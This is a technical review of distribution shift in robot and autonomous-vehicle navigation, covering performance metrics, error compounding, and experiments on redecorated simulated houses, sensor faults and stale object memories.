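# Distribution shift in deployed navigation systems: changing layouts, seasons and pedestrian behaviour

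## How a navigation policy can go out of date

Robots and driverless cars navigate using learned rules and stored maps. Engineers train the rules on data from particular places and a particular period, and record the maps on particular dates. The machines then work for months or years in buildings and streets that keep changing. When someone repaints a wall, snow covers the kerb or a road crew closes a lane, the old data no longer match the place. Distribution shift is the statistical term for this mismatch between the situations in a system's training and those it meets in use.

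A navigation policy is the learned rule that turns what a robot or vehicle senses, and its goal, into its next movement. A policy can go out of date without any change to its software when its surroundings change. This problem, called distribution shift, affects learned models of every sort. Navigation adds a further difficulty because a robot acts on its errors, and each movement determines what its sensors pick up next.

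### The parts of a navigation system

In a robot that carries linen through a hospital, perception turns camera images and laser range readings into a description of the surroundings, including the floor, walls, doors, trolleys and people. Localisation estimates where the robot is on a map. The map, or more generally the memory, holds what earlier visits recorded, such as the position of the walls and the last known place of the linen cupboard. Prediction estimates where the people nearby will be in the next few seconds. The choice of movement combines all of this with the goal to produce a route, then a speed and a steering angle. Paudel (2022), in *Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift*, divides the same work into perception, planning and control. Paudel also notes that many robots build the map and estimate their position on it at the same time, which is called simultaneous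 localisation and mapping (SLAM).

Some of these parts are learned and some are stored. Perception usually relies on a neural network trained on images, and prediction often relies on a model fitted to recordings of people walking or driving. The map is a stored record, and localisation compares live readings with it using geometry, learned image features or both. The system may choose movements using a hand-written planner, which searches the map for an efficient route, or a learned rule. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) contrast such modular designs with end-to-end policies, in which a single network turns observations directly into actions and engineers have no separate map or prediction to inspect.

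Stale memories and outdated learned rules need different repairs. A stale memory is a stored map or object location that was right when recorded but is now wrong, and a new recording fixes it. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018), a working group's recommendations on how to test navigation, notes that the maps SLAM produces are prone to this kind of error when the environment changes over time. A learned rule has no single entry to correct. If the prediction model has learned that people step aside for the robot, and they have stopped doing so, engineers need to collect new data and retrain the model. An error in one part of the system can also cause errors in another. For example, a perception network that misreads a repainted wall can throw off localisation even though the map is still accurate.

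### What changes, and in what pattern

P is the distribution of situations in training, meaning how often each kind of situation occurs there, and Qₜ is the distribution at time t during use. A situation includes the view, how people and objects react, and the correct movement. Distribution shift means that Qₜ differs from P. Q has a subscript because the distribution can keep changing during deployment. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses the same set-up, with a fixed nominal distribution, under which the model performs satisfactorily, and a deployment distribution that may differ at every time step.

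The simplest change is in appearance. The sensor readings change while the layout and the correct route stay the same, as when a white corridor turns green. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone's vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Machine learning researchers call this covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change but the relation between an input and its correct answer does not.

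A change of response is harder to spot in a single image. The robot gets the same view and makes the same movement, but the result is different. For example, worn brakes lengthen the stopping distance, and pedestrians who once kept well away from a delivery robot get used to it and keep walking.

The correct action can also change while the view hardly does. When a city makes a street one-way, the street looks the same apart from a sign or two, but a turn that used to be correct is now illegal. When a hospital moves its linen cupboard to another floor, the corridor to the old cupboard looks the same but is no longer the right route. Sinha and colleagues use "concept shift" for fundamental changes in the process that generates the data. The term is broad enough to cover both changes of response and changes in the correct action.

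A real event can combine several kinds of shift. Snow whitens the image, lengthens the braking distance and lowers the appropriate speed. Paudel's division of shifts into visual and structural differences would cover the whiteness and the snowbanks, but it does not obviously cover pedestrians who start walking in the road because the pavement is icy.

Changes also differ in their pattern over time:

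| Pattern | In a building | On a street |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden and lasting | A new partition wall goes up over a weekend | A junction becomes a roundabout |
| Gradual | Boxes and spare beds creep into a corridor over months | Lane markings wear away |
| Recurring | The lobby fills with people every noon | Leaves fall every autumn |
| One-off | A burst pipe closes a hall for an afternoon | An overturned lorry blocks a lane for an hour |

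The pattern of change limits which repairs can work. Training data that cover a full cycle can prepare a policy for a recurring change, but they do little for a one-off change. A one-off change is over before anyone could retrain the policy, so the system has to cope with it unprepared or stop safely. Gradual change is hard to detect because each day looks much like the day before. A comparison with last week may show nothing, even when a comparison with the training data would show a large difference.

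### Measures of performance

Not every shift is harmful. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) calls a shift harmful if it lowers performance by more than a tolerance the user fixes in advance, and benign otherwise, however different the inputs look. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar idea to a drone that avoids obstacles by vision. Wind or a different density of obstacles counts only if it affects the drone's performance. In both papers, whether a shift matters depends on how performance is measured.

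The most common measure is the success rate, the share of trips or episodes in which the system reaches its goal under the rules of the test, which vary. Anderson and colleagues recommend counting a success only if the robot signals that it has finished, so that merely passing the goal does not count, and is then within twice its own body width of the goal. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) gives 3 metres as the usual threshold in tests of robots that follow directions in ordinary language. A small robot that stops 2 metres from the goal would therefore meet the 3-metre threshold but not the one Anderson and colleagues recommend.

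Success rate ignores detours. Anderson and colleagues proposed SPL, success weighted by path length, to count them. Each trip scores

S × ℓ / max(p, ℓ),

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓ is the length of the shortest route and p is the length of the route the robot took. SPL is the average over all trips. A robot with a stale map may drive up to a door that is now locked, turn round and arrive after 60 metres when the shortest open route was 30. It scores a full success, but an SPL of only 0.5.

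SPL has known faults. It gives the same score, 0.5, to a robot that completes half its trips by the shortest route and to one that completes every trip but travels twice the shortest distance. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that SPL ignores time, so a robot loses no points for pausing, turning on the spot or waiting five minutes for a crowd to clear. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) adds that a robot must follow the best path closely to score well on short routes but can deviate widely on long ones, so scores can't be compared between sets of routes of very different length. A renovation that lengthens most routes can therefore change the SPL even if the robot navigates as well as before.

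Collision rate and time between interventions matter more for machines that work among people. Collision rate is the number of contacts with people or objects per trip, per hour or per kilometre, and the unit has to be stated. Time between interventions is the running time divided by the number of times a person has to take over, restart or correct the system. It depends partly on how nervous that person is. All of these figures hold only within the system's operating scope, which is the roads, places, times and weather in which it may run without a human driver. A company that suspends its service whenever it snows will report better numbers in January than if it ran the same policy in the snow.

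Averages bring a further problem. As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose that the linen robot succeeds on 0.95 of its trips. Builders then alter one wing. The 30% of trips that cross the altered area now succeed at a rate of 0.60, and the rest stay at 0.95. The average is

0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.845.

The overall rate falls by only about ten points, but the rate on trips through the altered wing falls by 35 points, and those trips produce about 77% of all failures. With a tolerance of 0.15 on the overall rate, the shift would count as benign. The overall rate also depends on the mix of trips. If the hospital reorganises its wards so that 60% of trips cross the altered wing, the average drops to 0.74, although the robot does no worse on either sort of trip. Sinha and colleagues describe the same problem with a household robot that does well on average over ten tasks but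 sweeps floors badly, and then goes to customers who mostly want their floors swept.

### A limit on the harm

Statistics does offer a general limit on how much a shift can cost. Give every trip a loss between 0 for a perfect trip and 1 for complete failure, and write L(P) and L(Q) for the expected loss in training and at some moment of use. Then

L(Q) ≤ L(P) + TV(P, Q).

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. It runs from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap. Going from P to Q moves an amount TV of probability from some situations to others. In the worst case, all of it moves from situations with loss 0 to situations with loss 1, which raises the expected loss by TV. The bound follows formally from a lemma in *On Learning Continuous Pairwise Markov Random Fields* (2020),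 which states that if a quantity's absolute value never exceeds c, its expectations under two distributions differ by at most 2c times the distance between them. Subtracting one half from the loss makes c equal to one half, so the expected loss changes by at most TV.

The bound gives the largest possible rise in the failure rate, not the expected rise. If nothing like the altered wing occurred in training, 30% of the probability has moved, so the distance is 0.30 and the failure rate could rise from 0.05 to as much as 0.35. In the illustration it rose to 0.155. If every wall in the hospital were repainted, no camera image would match any training image. The distance would be 1 and the bound would allow any failure rate, yet a robot that steers by laser range readings might drive exactly as before. A small distance gives a more useful limit, but only on the average failure rate. With a distance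 of 0.01, one trip in a hundred could still change from a safe arrival to a collision.

The distance is also hard to use. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A survey on domain adaptation theory*, point out that nobody can estimate it from finite samples for arbitrary distributions, and that the resulting bound is very loose because the distance ignores the kind of model in use. They present an older version that compares only the inputs and needs an extra term for the disagreement between the old correct answers and the new ones. A newly one-way street would show up in that extra term. The images barely change, so the distance between the inputs is close to zero, and a comparison of images alone would miss the change.

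### How one wrong movement leads to others

A policy can also cause a distribution shift through its own mistakes. Suppose it learned from a human driver who always kept to the middle of the corridor, and glare from a newly polished floor makes the robot turn a few degrees too early. Its camera now faces the wall at an angle that never occurred in the training data, so its next movement is more likely to be wrong as well, and the robot drifts further from the situations it was trained on.

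*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how many mistakes a policy can make when one mistake leads to others. Let ε be the probability that the policy makes a mistake in a situation the human expert would have met, and let a trip have T steps. If mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, the expected number would be Tε. In the worst case it grows as T²ε, because there are T occasions for a first mistake, each with probability of about ε, and a first mistake can spoil up to T later steps. For a trip of 200 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected number rises from 0.2 to as many as 40. Some problems do show this quadratic growth, but in many the number grows more slowly. Much depends on whether the robot can recover. A wrong turn in a wide lobby delays it by a few seconds, while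 one on a ramp may end the trip.

In DAgger, the learned policy drives, and an expert gives the right movement for each situation it reaches. These answers are added to the training data, and the policy is trained again. Over several rounds, the data come to include the policy's own mistakes and how to recover from them. Where recovery is easy, the expected number of mistakes then grows only in proportion to the number of steps, T. But the expert gave those answers for the building as it was during training. A later change to the building can cause new mistakes, leading to views from which the policy hasn't learned to recover.

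Errors also cluster because, as Sinha and colleagues observe, engineers usually train perception on shuffled images from many trips and all kinds of weather, whereas any single trip has one kind of weather. A network that misses 2% of pedestrians overall may miss few on dry days and many in a row in sleet, and a run of misses is far more dangerous than the same number scattered over a month. Agia's thesis on robots that handle objects, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), likewise treats open-ended variability, distribution shift and compounding errors as problems that jointly undermine a policy in use.

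### Why failures go unnoticed

A simulator's test program has the true positions of the robot and the goal, so it can score every trip immediately, but the hospital robot has only its own estimate of where it is. If that estimate is off by one door, the robot stops at the wrong room, signals that it has finished and logs a success. A nurse who finds the linen there may simply carry it next door without telling anyone. A stale memory can persist for months like this because the robot's records are consistent with one another, even though they no longer match the building.

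Podkopaev and Ramdas's method for tracking a model's error rate needs the true answers for at least some predictions, either immediately or in later batches. In navigation, these answers come from complaints, inspections or people reviewing recordings, often days later, and for most trips they never come. Interventions also provide some answers, but only when someone is watching, so a company that removes the safety drivers from its cars loses this source when it starts to rely on the policy alone. Engineers can still use input alarms, which compare new sensor data with old, without waiting for the true answers that failure alarms need to track errors.

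Sinha and colleagues note that reliability requirements make whole-system failures extremely rare even when the learned parts err often, so a fleet that uploads data only after an incident will miss most of the errors that matter. For example, a perception network may fail to detect people in dark coats every winter evening, but these errors will not appear in any incident report until one of those people steps into the road.

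## Repainted walls and replaced objects in simulated houses

A simulator can score every trip, and it lets an experimenter change one thing in a building while keeping everything else the same, which rarely happens in a real renovation. Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026) used both advantages to find out which changes in a house's appearance make a navigation policy fail. In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, a workshop paper for the 2026 Conference on Robot Learning, they trained agents (simulated robots together with their navigation policies) in one version of a house and tested them in versions with new paint, new lamps or a new bed.

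### Five houses and six kinds of change

The five houses come from ProcTHOR, a collection of computer-generated homes. Each agent has to find one object in one house. The object is a bed in three of the houses, a fridge in another and a television in the last. At each step, the agent receives a small colour image and chooses to move forward 25 centimetres, turn 30 degrees left or right, or tilt its camera up or down. A trip succeeds if the object is in view and within 1.5 metres before 200 steps have passed. Anderson and colleagues recommend requiring the agent to signal that it has finished. This test has no such requirement, so an agent that was about to walk past the bed still scores a success.

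Six things can change: the surfaces of walls, floors and ceilings; the lighting; the sky outside; the goal object; the other objects; and clutter, meaning two to eight small items on tables and other furniture. A new object is always the same type as the old one and stands in the same place. (The next section covers objects that move.) The researchers replaced the goal object only in the four houses where they had a substitute with the same footprint.

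They then checked in the simulator that each altered house had the same reachable floor positions and the same number of goal objects as the original. Every test used the same 25 starting poses, drawn from positions the agents had not visited in training. The change was therefore almost purely one of appearance, and routes that were correct before it stayed correct, apart from differences of up to half a metre where the new goal object had a different shape.

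### Eight kinds of agent

All the agents used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. They earned 10 points for finding the object and 1 point for each metre they moved closer to it, and lost 0.01 points per step. They differed mainly in where their vision came from and how they chose movements.

The simplest agent is trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm that adjusts the policy a little after each batch of trials. It is trained end-to-end, using images from only one house. A variant adds augmentation, randomly changing the brightness, contrast and colour of the images during training.

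Three further PPO agents each use a different large vision network (I-JEPA, MAE or DINOv2), pretrained on a big collection of images. This network turns each camera image into a list of numbers called features. Its weights are frozen, and only a small network on top learns to steer.

The other three agents learn a world model, a network that predicts the result of each possible movement. DreamerV3 trains its model partly by reconstructing the camera image. TD-MPC2 skips the reconstruction and predicts only its own internal state, the reward and the long-term value. Before each movement, it samples hundreds of short action sequences, runs them through the model and favours those with the best predicted outcome. The last agent combines TD-MPC2 with frozen DINOv2 features.

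The researchers trained each type for 300,000 steps in each house, five times with different random seeds, producing 200 agents. Each agent stayed in one house, so the results apply to a robot whose familiar building is redecorated, and provide little evidence about a robot that enters a new one.

### One change at a time

Averaged over the eight types, success was 0.94 in the unchanged houses. It was still 0.94 with clutter, 0.92 with new lighting, 0.90 with new objects other than the goal, 0.89 with a new sky and 0.86 with a new goal object. New surfaces brought it down to 0.66. The averages hide large differences between agents:

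| Agent | Unchanged | New lighting | New sky | New goal object | New surfaces | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, end-to-end | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| PPO with augmentation | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| PPO on frozen I-JEPA | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| PPO on frozen MAE | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| PPO on frozen DINOv2 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
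| DreamerV3 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| TD-MPC2 on frozen DINOv2 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

The goal-object column covers the four houses with a replaceable goal. Five DreamerV3 runs never learned their original house. Only the last column includes these runs, so DreamerV3's figure for all changes should be compared with 0.77 in the unchanged houses.

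Changing the surfaces did the most damage to every type of agent except end-to-end PPO, for which a new goal object was just as bad. Walls and floors fill most of the view, so a repaint changes most of the policy's input. Another possible reason is that the goal never moved during training, so an agent may have partly memorised the way to it, using a green wall or a tiled floor as a landmark. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the loss of such landmarks from a general sensitivity to colour and texture. The fix depends on the cause, because a policy that relied on landmarks would need to relearn the route, while one confused by texture would need better vision.

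Real robots show a similar weakness. *Mask World Model* (2026) reports tests of robot arms on four tasks, with 20 trials per task, after changes to the tablecloth, the lighting or the colour of the objects. A new tablecloth pattern did the most harm. With it, one policy succeeded in only 3.8% of trials and the paper's own method in 27.5%, compared with 56.3% for that method under new lighting. A robot arm at a table differs greatly from a robot in a corridor, but in both cases the large background surfaces mattered more than the light.

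### All the changes together

With every change in place, end-to-end PPO's score fell from 0.94 to 0.29. The best agent, TD-MPC2 on DINOv2 features, stayed between 0.80 and 0.83 over three rounds of testing. Its score varied between rounds because its planning is partly random.

Results varied widely between houses. In P3, no agent type achieved a success rate above 0.50 after the combined change, and end-to-end PPO managed only 0.04. The same type of agent kept 0.79 in P2, but P2 is the smallest house, and its goal, a bed, stayed the same in the combined change because the researchers had no substitute for it. New surfaces alone lowered average success from 0.96 to 0.87 in one house and from 0.90 to 0.32 in another. Each house was repainted only once, so it is unclear whether P3 is a difficult house or its new surfaces were unusually difficult. Surfaces remain the most harmful factor on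 average when any one house is left out.

Adding up the losses from each change tested separately did not accurately predict the loss from the combined change. For PPO, the separate losses sum to 94 percentage points, which would leave no successful trips, but the combined loss was 64 points. For TD-MPC2, the sum was too low, at 34 points compared with a combined loss of 45.

Part of the explanation is that a trip can fail only once, so if a new bed and a new floor would each ruin the same trip, adding their effects counts that failure twice. This happened with PPO, which lost 35 points when only the surfaces changed, but just 15 more when new surfaces were added last, after the other changes had already made many trips fail.

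A rough check treats the changes as independent and multiplies the shares of success that remain after each one. With the averages in the table and the small effects of clutter and other objects, this gives about 0.26 for PPO, close to the measured 0.29, but about 0.67 for TD-MPC2, well above the measured 0.51 to 0.54. Overlapping failures can't explain that gap. One plausible explanation is that TD-MPC2 had several cues for the same decision. It could then use either the walls or the furniture when the other changed, but had nothing to fall back on when both did, a weakness that tests of single changes would not reveal.

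### Small image changes that do great harm

The most important result for monitoring concerns the new goal object. Srivastava and colleagues measured how much images changed by comparing the views from the 25 starting poses. They counted how often each brightness value from 0 to 255 occurred in the red, green and blue channels, then computed the Wasserstein-1 or "earth mover's" distance between the counts before and after a change. This distance is the average number of levels by which pixel values would have to shift to turn one set of counts into the other.

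A new goal object shifted the colours by about one level, and PPO's success fell from 0.94 to 0.58. New lighting shifted them by about five and a half levels but left PPO's success almost unchanged. The new sky shifted them by nearly the same amount as the new lighting, but PPO's success fell by 19 points.

If a bed fills 2% of the pixels and each of those pixels changes by 50 levels, the distance is at most 1, even though the agent recognises its destination by those pixels. The measure also does not account for where in the image a colour occurs, and an agent that starts in another room may not see the bed.

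Larger colour shifts did not always lead to larger drops in success. In house P1, new surfaces shifted the colours by about 71 levels and lowered PPO's success by 14 points, while a new bed shifted them by 1 level and lowered it by 41 points. The repaints of P0 and P4 shifted the colours by almost the same amount (8.3 and 8.5 levels), but average success fell by 9 points in P0 and by 31 in P4.

The size of a change partly predicts the loss of success. Over all 69 altered houses, the rank correlation between the colour shift and the average loss was 0.73, where 1 would mean that a larger shift always went with a larger loss and 0 would mean no relation. This is mostly because repaints tend to produce both large shifts and large losses. The correlation was 0.37 among changes without a repaint and 0.11 among repaints. Pixel-by-pixel differences between images correlated more strongly with the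 loss, at 0.86 overall and 0.62 without repaints, because they keep some information about where the change occurred. The correlation between colour shift and loss also depended on the agent. Without repaints, it was 0.70 for TD-MPC2 and only 0.10 for PPO.

New lighting moved this colour distance by at least 3.0 levels in every house, while a new goal object moved it by at most 1.2. An alarm with a threshold low enough to catch the new object would therefore also go off for every change in lighting. The input alarms covered in a later section compare learned features instead of raw colours, but they face the same difficulty, because whether a shift is harmful depends on what the policy does with the input. With a tolerance of ten points, the new goal object is harmful for PPO but benign for TD-MPC2, although the pictures come from the same houses.

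### Pretrained vision as a defence

A network trained on a large and varied set of images has processed many kinds of walls and beds, so its features should change less when a house is redecorated. This was true of DINOv2 in the simulated houses, where PPO on DINOv2 features kept 0.66 under the combined change, against 0.29 for end-to-end PPO. But PPO kept only 0.25 with MAE features and 0.37 with I-JEPA features, so pretraining by itself guarantees very little. The DINOv2 network was larger and trained on more images than the other two, and the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

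It is also unclear how much of the best agent's advantage comes from planning. PPO and TD-MPC2 differ in their learning algorithm and number of trainable parameters, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the world model. Even the best agent was vulnerable to repainting, which hardly affected it in three houses but lowered its success rate in P3 from 1.00 to 0.70.

Augmentation gave PPO a 20-point advantage in houses with new surfaces, lighting, sky and objects after 150,000 training steps, but only a 6-point advantage after 300,000, which could be due to chance. Over the same period, the augmented agent improved from 0.84 to 0.93 in its original house but got worse in the changed houses. An engineer who tested only in the original house would have missed the decline.

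Freezing can also reduce performance. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) reports that a robot-arm policy succeeded on 97.0% of a standard set of tasks when its DINOv2 network continued training, and on 77.2% when the network was frozen. The frozen network did no better than one trained from scratch, because its features kept too little of the fine detail the arm needed. Finding a fridge requires less precision, and in the simulated houses freezing DINOv2 lowered PPO's score by only about two points before any change to the houses.

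Another approach is to train the vision network directly to ignore changes in appearance. Zhalehmehrabi, Tezze and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Scene Transfer for PointGoal Navigation via Privileged-Sensor–Guided Contrastive Learning*, replayed the same routes through simulated rooms that had the same geometry but looked different. They trained a network to produce similar features for matching views. For other pairs of views, they used laser range readings to help decide how far apart the features should be, so that places with similar arrangements of obstacles had fairly similar features. The robot needs the laser only for this training and later steers by camera. In their simulated tests, the method did better than large pretrained vision models under severe changes of appearance.

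### What five houses can establish

All results so far from the redecorated houses come from simulations of five houses, each with one fixed goal. Replacement objects differ from the originals in shape as well as colour, so "appearance" does not fully describe that change. The researchers chose their statistical tests for the DINOv2 agents after seeing those agents' average scores, which makes these comparisons weaker evidence than if they had chosen the tests beforehand. The study is also an early report, published as a workshop paper. Its strongest evidence is the comparison of each agent with itself before and after a change, because the policy, starting poses and task stayed the same. The exact figures would probably differ with five other houses.

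### Faults in cameras, depth sensors and instructions

The same policies can fail in an unchanged house if their inputs deteriorate. *RobustNav* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) set the pattern for such tests with seven camera faults and four movement faults. Simulated dirt and droplets on the lens cut one agent's success rate from 98.8% to 33.6%.

*SpikingNav* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used the same camera faults to compare a conventional agent with one built from spiking neurons, which pass on a signal only when their accumulated input crosses a threshold. Averaged over the faults, the conventional agent's success rate at finding objects fell from 31.05% to 8.45%, and the spiking agent's fell from 34.12% to 13.71%. Both agents failed on most trips even with a clean camera, so neither is close to practical use. But when the researchers used the two vision networks to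 classify damaged photographs, the spiking one was slightly less accurate (31.3% against 34.4%). Accuracy on single images, like the size of a colour shift, is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent will navigate.

*NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test. It ran seven published agents in simulated copies of real buildings. Three of the agents follow written directions and four search for a named object. The tests covered eight camera faults, four depth-sensor faults and five kinds of altered instruction, but each agent faced only those that affected inputs it used.

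Random noise in depth readings caused the largest drops. It reduced success from 50% to 0% for an agent called VLFM and from 50% to 2% for one called L3MVN. VLFM builds its map from depth, so noisy distances corrupt the map it uses for every decision. WMNav, which fell only from 55% to 49%, makes its decisions from colour images and uses depth only to convert positions in the image into positions in the room. Camera faults were usually milder. Blur, flare and dirt lowered success by about 6 or 7 points on average, though dim light with sensor noise lowered it by about 30 points for two agents that rely on the camera alone. VLFM was the most robust of the seven agents against camera faults, keeping 94% of its normal success rate on average.

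Changes in the wording of directions hurt performance more than most camera faults did. Rewriting the directions in a professional or formal style, with rarer words but the same meaning, lowered success by 22 to 26 points for NaVid, 31 to 36 for Uni-NaVid and 37 to 40 for ETPNav. When the researchers blanked out every word they had classed as inessential, all three agents wandered almost at random. In a hospital, a new staff member who gives directions differently could cause this kind of shift.

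Jiang and colleagues then tried four remedies. They tested three of them on ETPNav, which without help kept 62% of its normal success under depth faults:

| Remedy for ETPNav | Success kept under camera faults | Success kept under depth faults |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, new fault in each image | 89% | 67% |
| Augmentation, one fault for a whole trip | 92% | 72% |
| The same with stronger faults | 94% | 75% |
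| Distillation | 93% | 85% |
| Adapters | 33% | 89% |

Augmentation here means training with faulty images and depth readings mixed in. In distillation, an agent trained this way teaches a second agent, which learns to reproduce its choices and internal features from corrupted inputs. Adapters are small correcting layers added to an otherwise fixed vision network. They were the best remedy for faulty depth readings but failed on faulty camera images, which the researchers attributed to a mismatch with ETPNav's image network. The training used the same types of fault as the tests, so the results measure how well an agent can prepare for anticipated faults.

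The last remedy uses a language model to rewrite each instruction before the trip, matching the style the agents saw in training and removing misleading text. A model fine-tuned for this raised the share of normal success that the agents kept by 14 points for NaVid, 20 for Uni-NaVid and 32 for ETPNav. A general-purpose model with a suitable prompt raised it by 3, 8 and 20 points, respectively.

The researchers also ran Uni-NaVid and ETPNav on a wheeled robot in a laboratory and counted the steps to the goal. Both needed 25 under normal conditions. In dim light with sensor noise, and again when the camera image cut out intermittently, Uni-NaVid failed because the camera was its only sensor. ETPNav, which also uses depth, arrived after 50 and 52 steps. Augmentation reduced these to 42 and 46, which is still 68% and 84% more than under normal conditions, a difference that a success rate would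 not measure. A professionally worded instruction made ETPNav fail and Uni-NaVid take 55 steps. With the rewriting model, ETPNav took 49 steps and Uni-NaVid took 33. Step counts from one laboratory can't show how often each agent would fail, but they are consistent with the simulations on which agent copes with which fault.

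## Objects moved between visits

Moving a bed, unlike repainting a room, makes the location in a robot's memory wrong, even though most of the house looks the same. *EvoNav-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of stale memory. An agent has to find three to five objects, one after another, in a simulated house, and some of the furniture may move between searches without the agent being told.

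### How the houses change

The houses come from ProcTHOR, like those in the redecoration experiments, but here the agent starts in a house it has never visited. It receives a description of the first object, such as a mug on the kitchen counter beside the sink, and searches until it decides to stop or uses up its budget. It succeeds if its final straight-line distance from the object is within 2 metres. The next search starts where the last one ended, and the agent keeps what it has stored.

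A program chooses the changes in advance. Before each search after the first, it changes one room of the house with probability 0.5. It favours rooms with many objects and gives triple weight to rooms the agent should already have visited. It never picks the room where the previous search should have ended, so that the change happens out of sight. The program assumes the agent took the shortest route between goals and doesn't use its actual path, so an agent that has strayed from that route may occasionally be in the room that changes.

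The change takes one of three forms. With probability 0.5, one large object moves, along with anything standing on it. With probability 0.4, everything in the room moves, but groups such as a desk and its chair stay together. With probability 0.1, every object moves independently. The program then chooses the next target, and multiplies a room's chance of containing it by nine if that room has just changed. Even so, 62% of targets in the full benchmark have never moved, and fewer than a fifth of the objects in the typical house have moved. Most of the agent's old memories are therefore still right, but it isn't told which ones.

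To save computing time, Wang and colleagues ran their comparison on part of the test set, with 90 houses and 365 searches.

### How a stored location misleads an agent

Many of these agents store their memory as entries for objects. The agent outlines the objects in each image, then uses depth readings and its own position to work out where they are in the house. If an object matches an existing entry in position and appearance, the agent merges the two. Otherwise it adds a new entry with a label, pictures and a location. A separate occupancy map records which parts of the floor are free, blocked or unexplored. The borders between explored and unexplored space are called frontiers. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, picks either a stored object to visit or a frontier to explore.

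The three published agents in the test use variations on this design. 3D-Mem stores snapshots, each showing several objects together. UniGoal and MSGNav build scene graphs, which link objects by their relations, and MSGNav attaches images to the links.

If someone moves a desk from the window to the door, the agent still has an entry for a desk at the window and will go there when asked for a desk. If it later sees the desk by the door, it may add a second entry without deleting the first. The occupancy map also marks the room as explored, so the room has no frontier to prompt the agent to look again.

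Stale entries can do harm even when the agent has correct information about the present. In *When Memory Lies*, Sun and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4o cross a small grid of ice and holes, giving it an accurate list of what each square contained at every step. When the model also received its old notes, about 14% of which had become wrong, it fell into a hole in 74.4% of attempts. It fell in 28.0% of attempts with no notes, and in 31.6% when it first removed the notes it judged out of date. The test used a toy grid and a model from 2024, so the rates won't carry over to a robot in a house, but the result shows that adding memory can make an agent perform worse.

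### Three simple strategies

Wang and colleagues compared the published agents with three strategies of their own, which all use object entries and explore in the same way.

Under frontier reset (Frontier-Update in the paper), the agent compares each new view with the occupancy map. If they conflict, for instance because a blocked patch of floor is now free, the agent abandons its current destination, rebuilds the map from what it sees next and resets the frontiers. It can then explore the changed room again, but it keeps all its object entries, including the stale ones.

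Check-then-revise (Fail-then-Update) adds a step in which the vision-language model judges whether the object is there when the agent reaches the stored place. If the object is missing, the agent deletes that entry and chooses again from the remaining entries and frontiers.

Forgetting (Stage-Reset) clears the object entries and the map before every search. The system therefore has no outdated information stored, but it also can't use what it learned earlier to shorten the route.

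### Results with perfect perception

Each agent was tested twice, once with perfect perception, where the simulator supplied the correct outline and name of every object in view, and once with predicted perception, where vision models estimated these from the images.

| Method | Success, perfect | SPL, perfect | Success, predicted | SPL, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniGoal | 20.0% | 14.9 | 12.9% | 7.9 |
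| 3D-Mem | 47.7% | 42.5 | 44.1% | 37.7 |
| MSGNav | 59.2% | 41.3 | 54.8% | 38.2 |
| Frontier reset | 61.1% | 48.8 | 42.2% | 32.5 |
| Forgetting | 61.9% | 45.1 | 46.8% | 29.6 |
| Check-then-revise | 67.4% | 53.3 | 49.0% | 35.8 |

With perfect perception, an agent that forgot everything before each search did better than all three published agents. The published agents also explore and choose targets in their own ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of memory. The three simple strategies are more alike. Of these, check-then-revise had the highest success rate and the shortest routes. Frontier reset and forgetting had almost the same success rate, but frontier reset took shorter routes.

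The reason is clearer when the searches after the first are split by whether the target had moved:

| Method | Moved, perfect | Not moved, perfect | Moved, predicted | Not moved, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniGoal | 12.8% | 18.7% | 9.2% | 10.8% |
| 3D-Mem | 40.4% | 56.0% | 40.4% | 48.1% |
| MSGNav | 51.4% | 64.5% | 50.7% | 57.8% |
| Frontier reset | 54.1% | 65.1% | 29.4% | 50.0% |
| Forgetting | 60.6% | 61.4% | 44.0% | 49.4% |
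| Check-then-revise | 68.8% | 66.3% | 52.3% | 47.9% |

With perfect perception, frontier reset scored 11 points lower on moved targets than on unmoved ones. Check-then-revise scored 68.8% on moved targets and 66.3% on unmoved ones. If a drop of up to ten points is tolerable, moving the target is a harmful shift for 3D-Mem, MSGNav and frontier reset, but a benign one for forgetting and check-then-revise.

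The advantage of check-then-revise on moved targets is probably due to chance. The percentages fit groups of about 109 moved and 166 unmoved targets, and a 5-point gap would often arise by chance in groups of that size. Check-then-revise also leads forgetting overall by about 20 searches out of 365, which is not decisive either. The gap between 54.1% and 68.8% on moved targets is stronger evidence, because those two strategies differ only in the check and the deletion.

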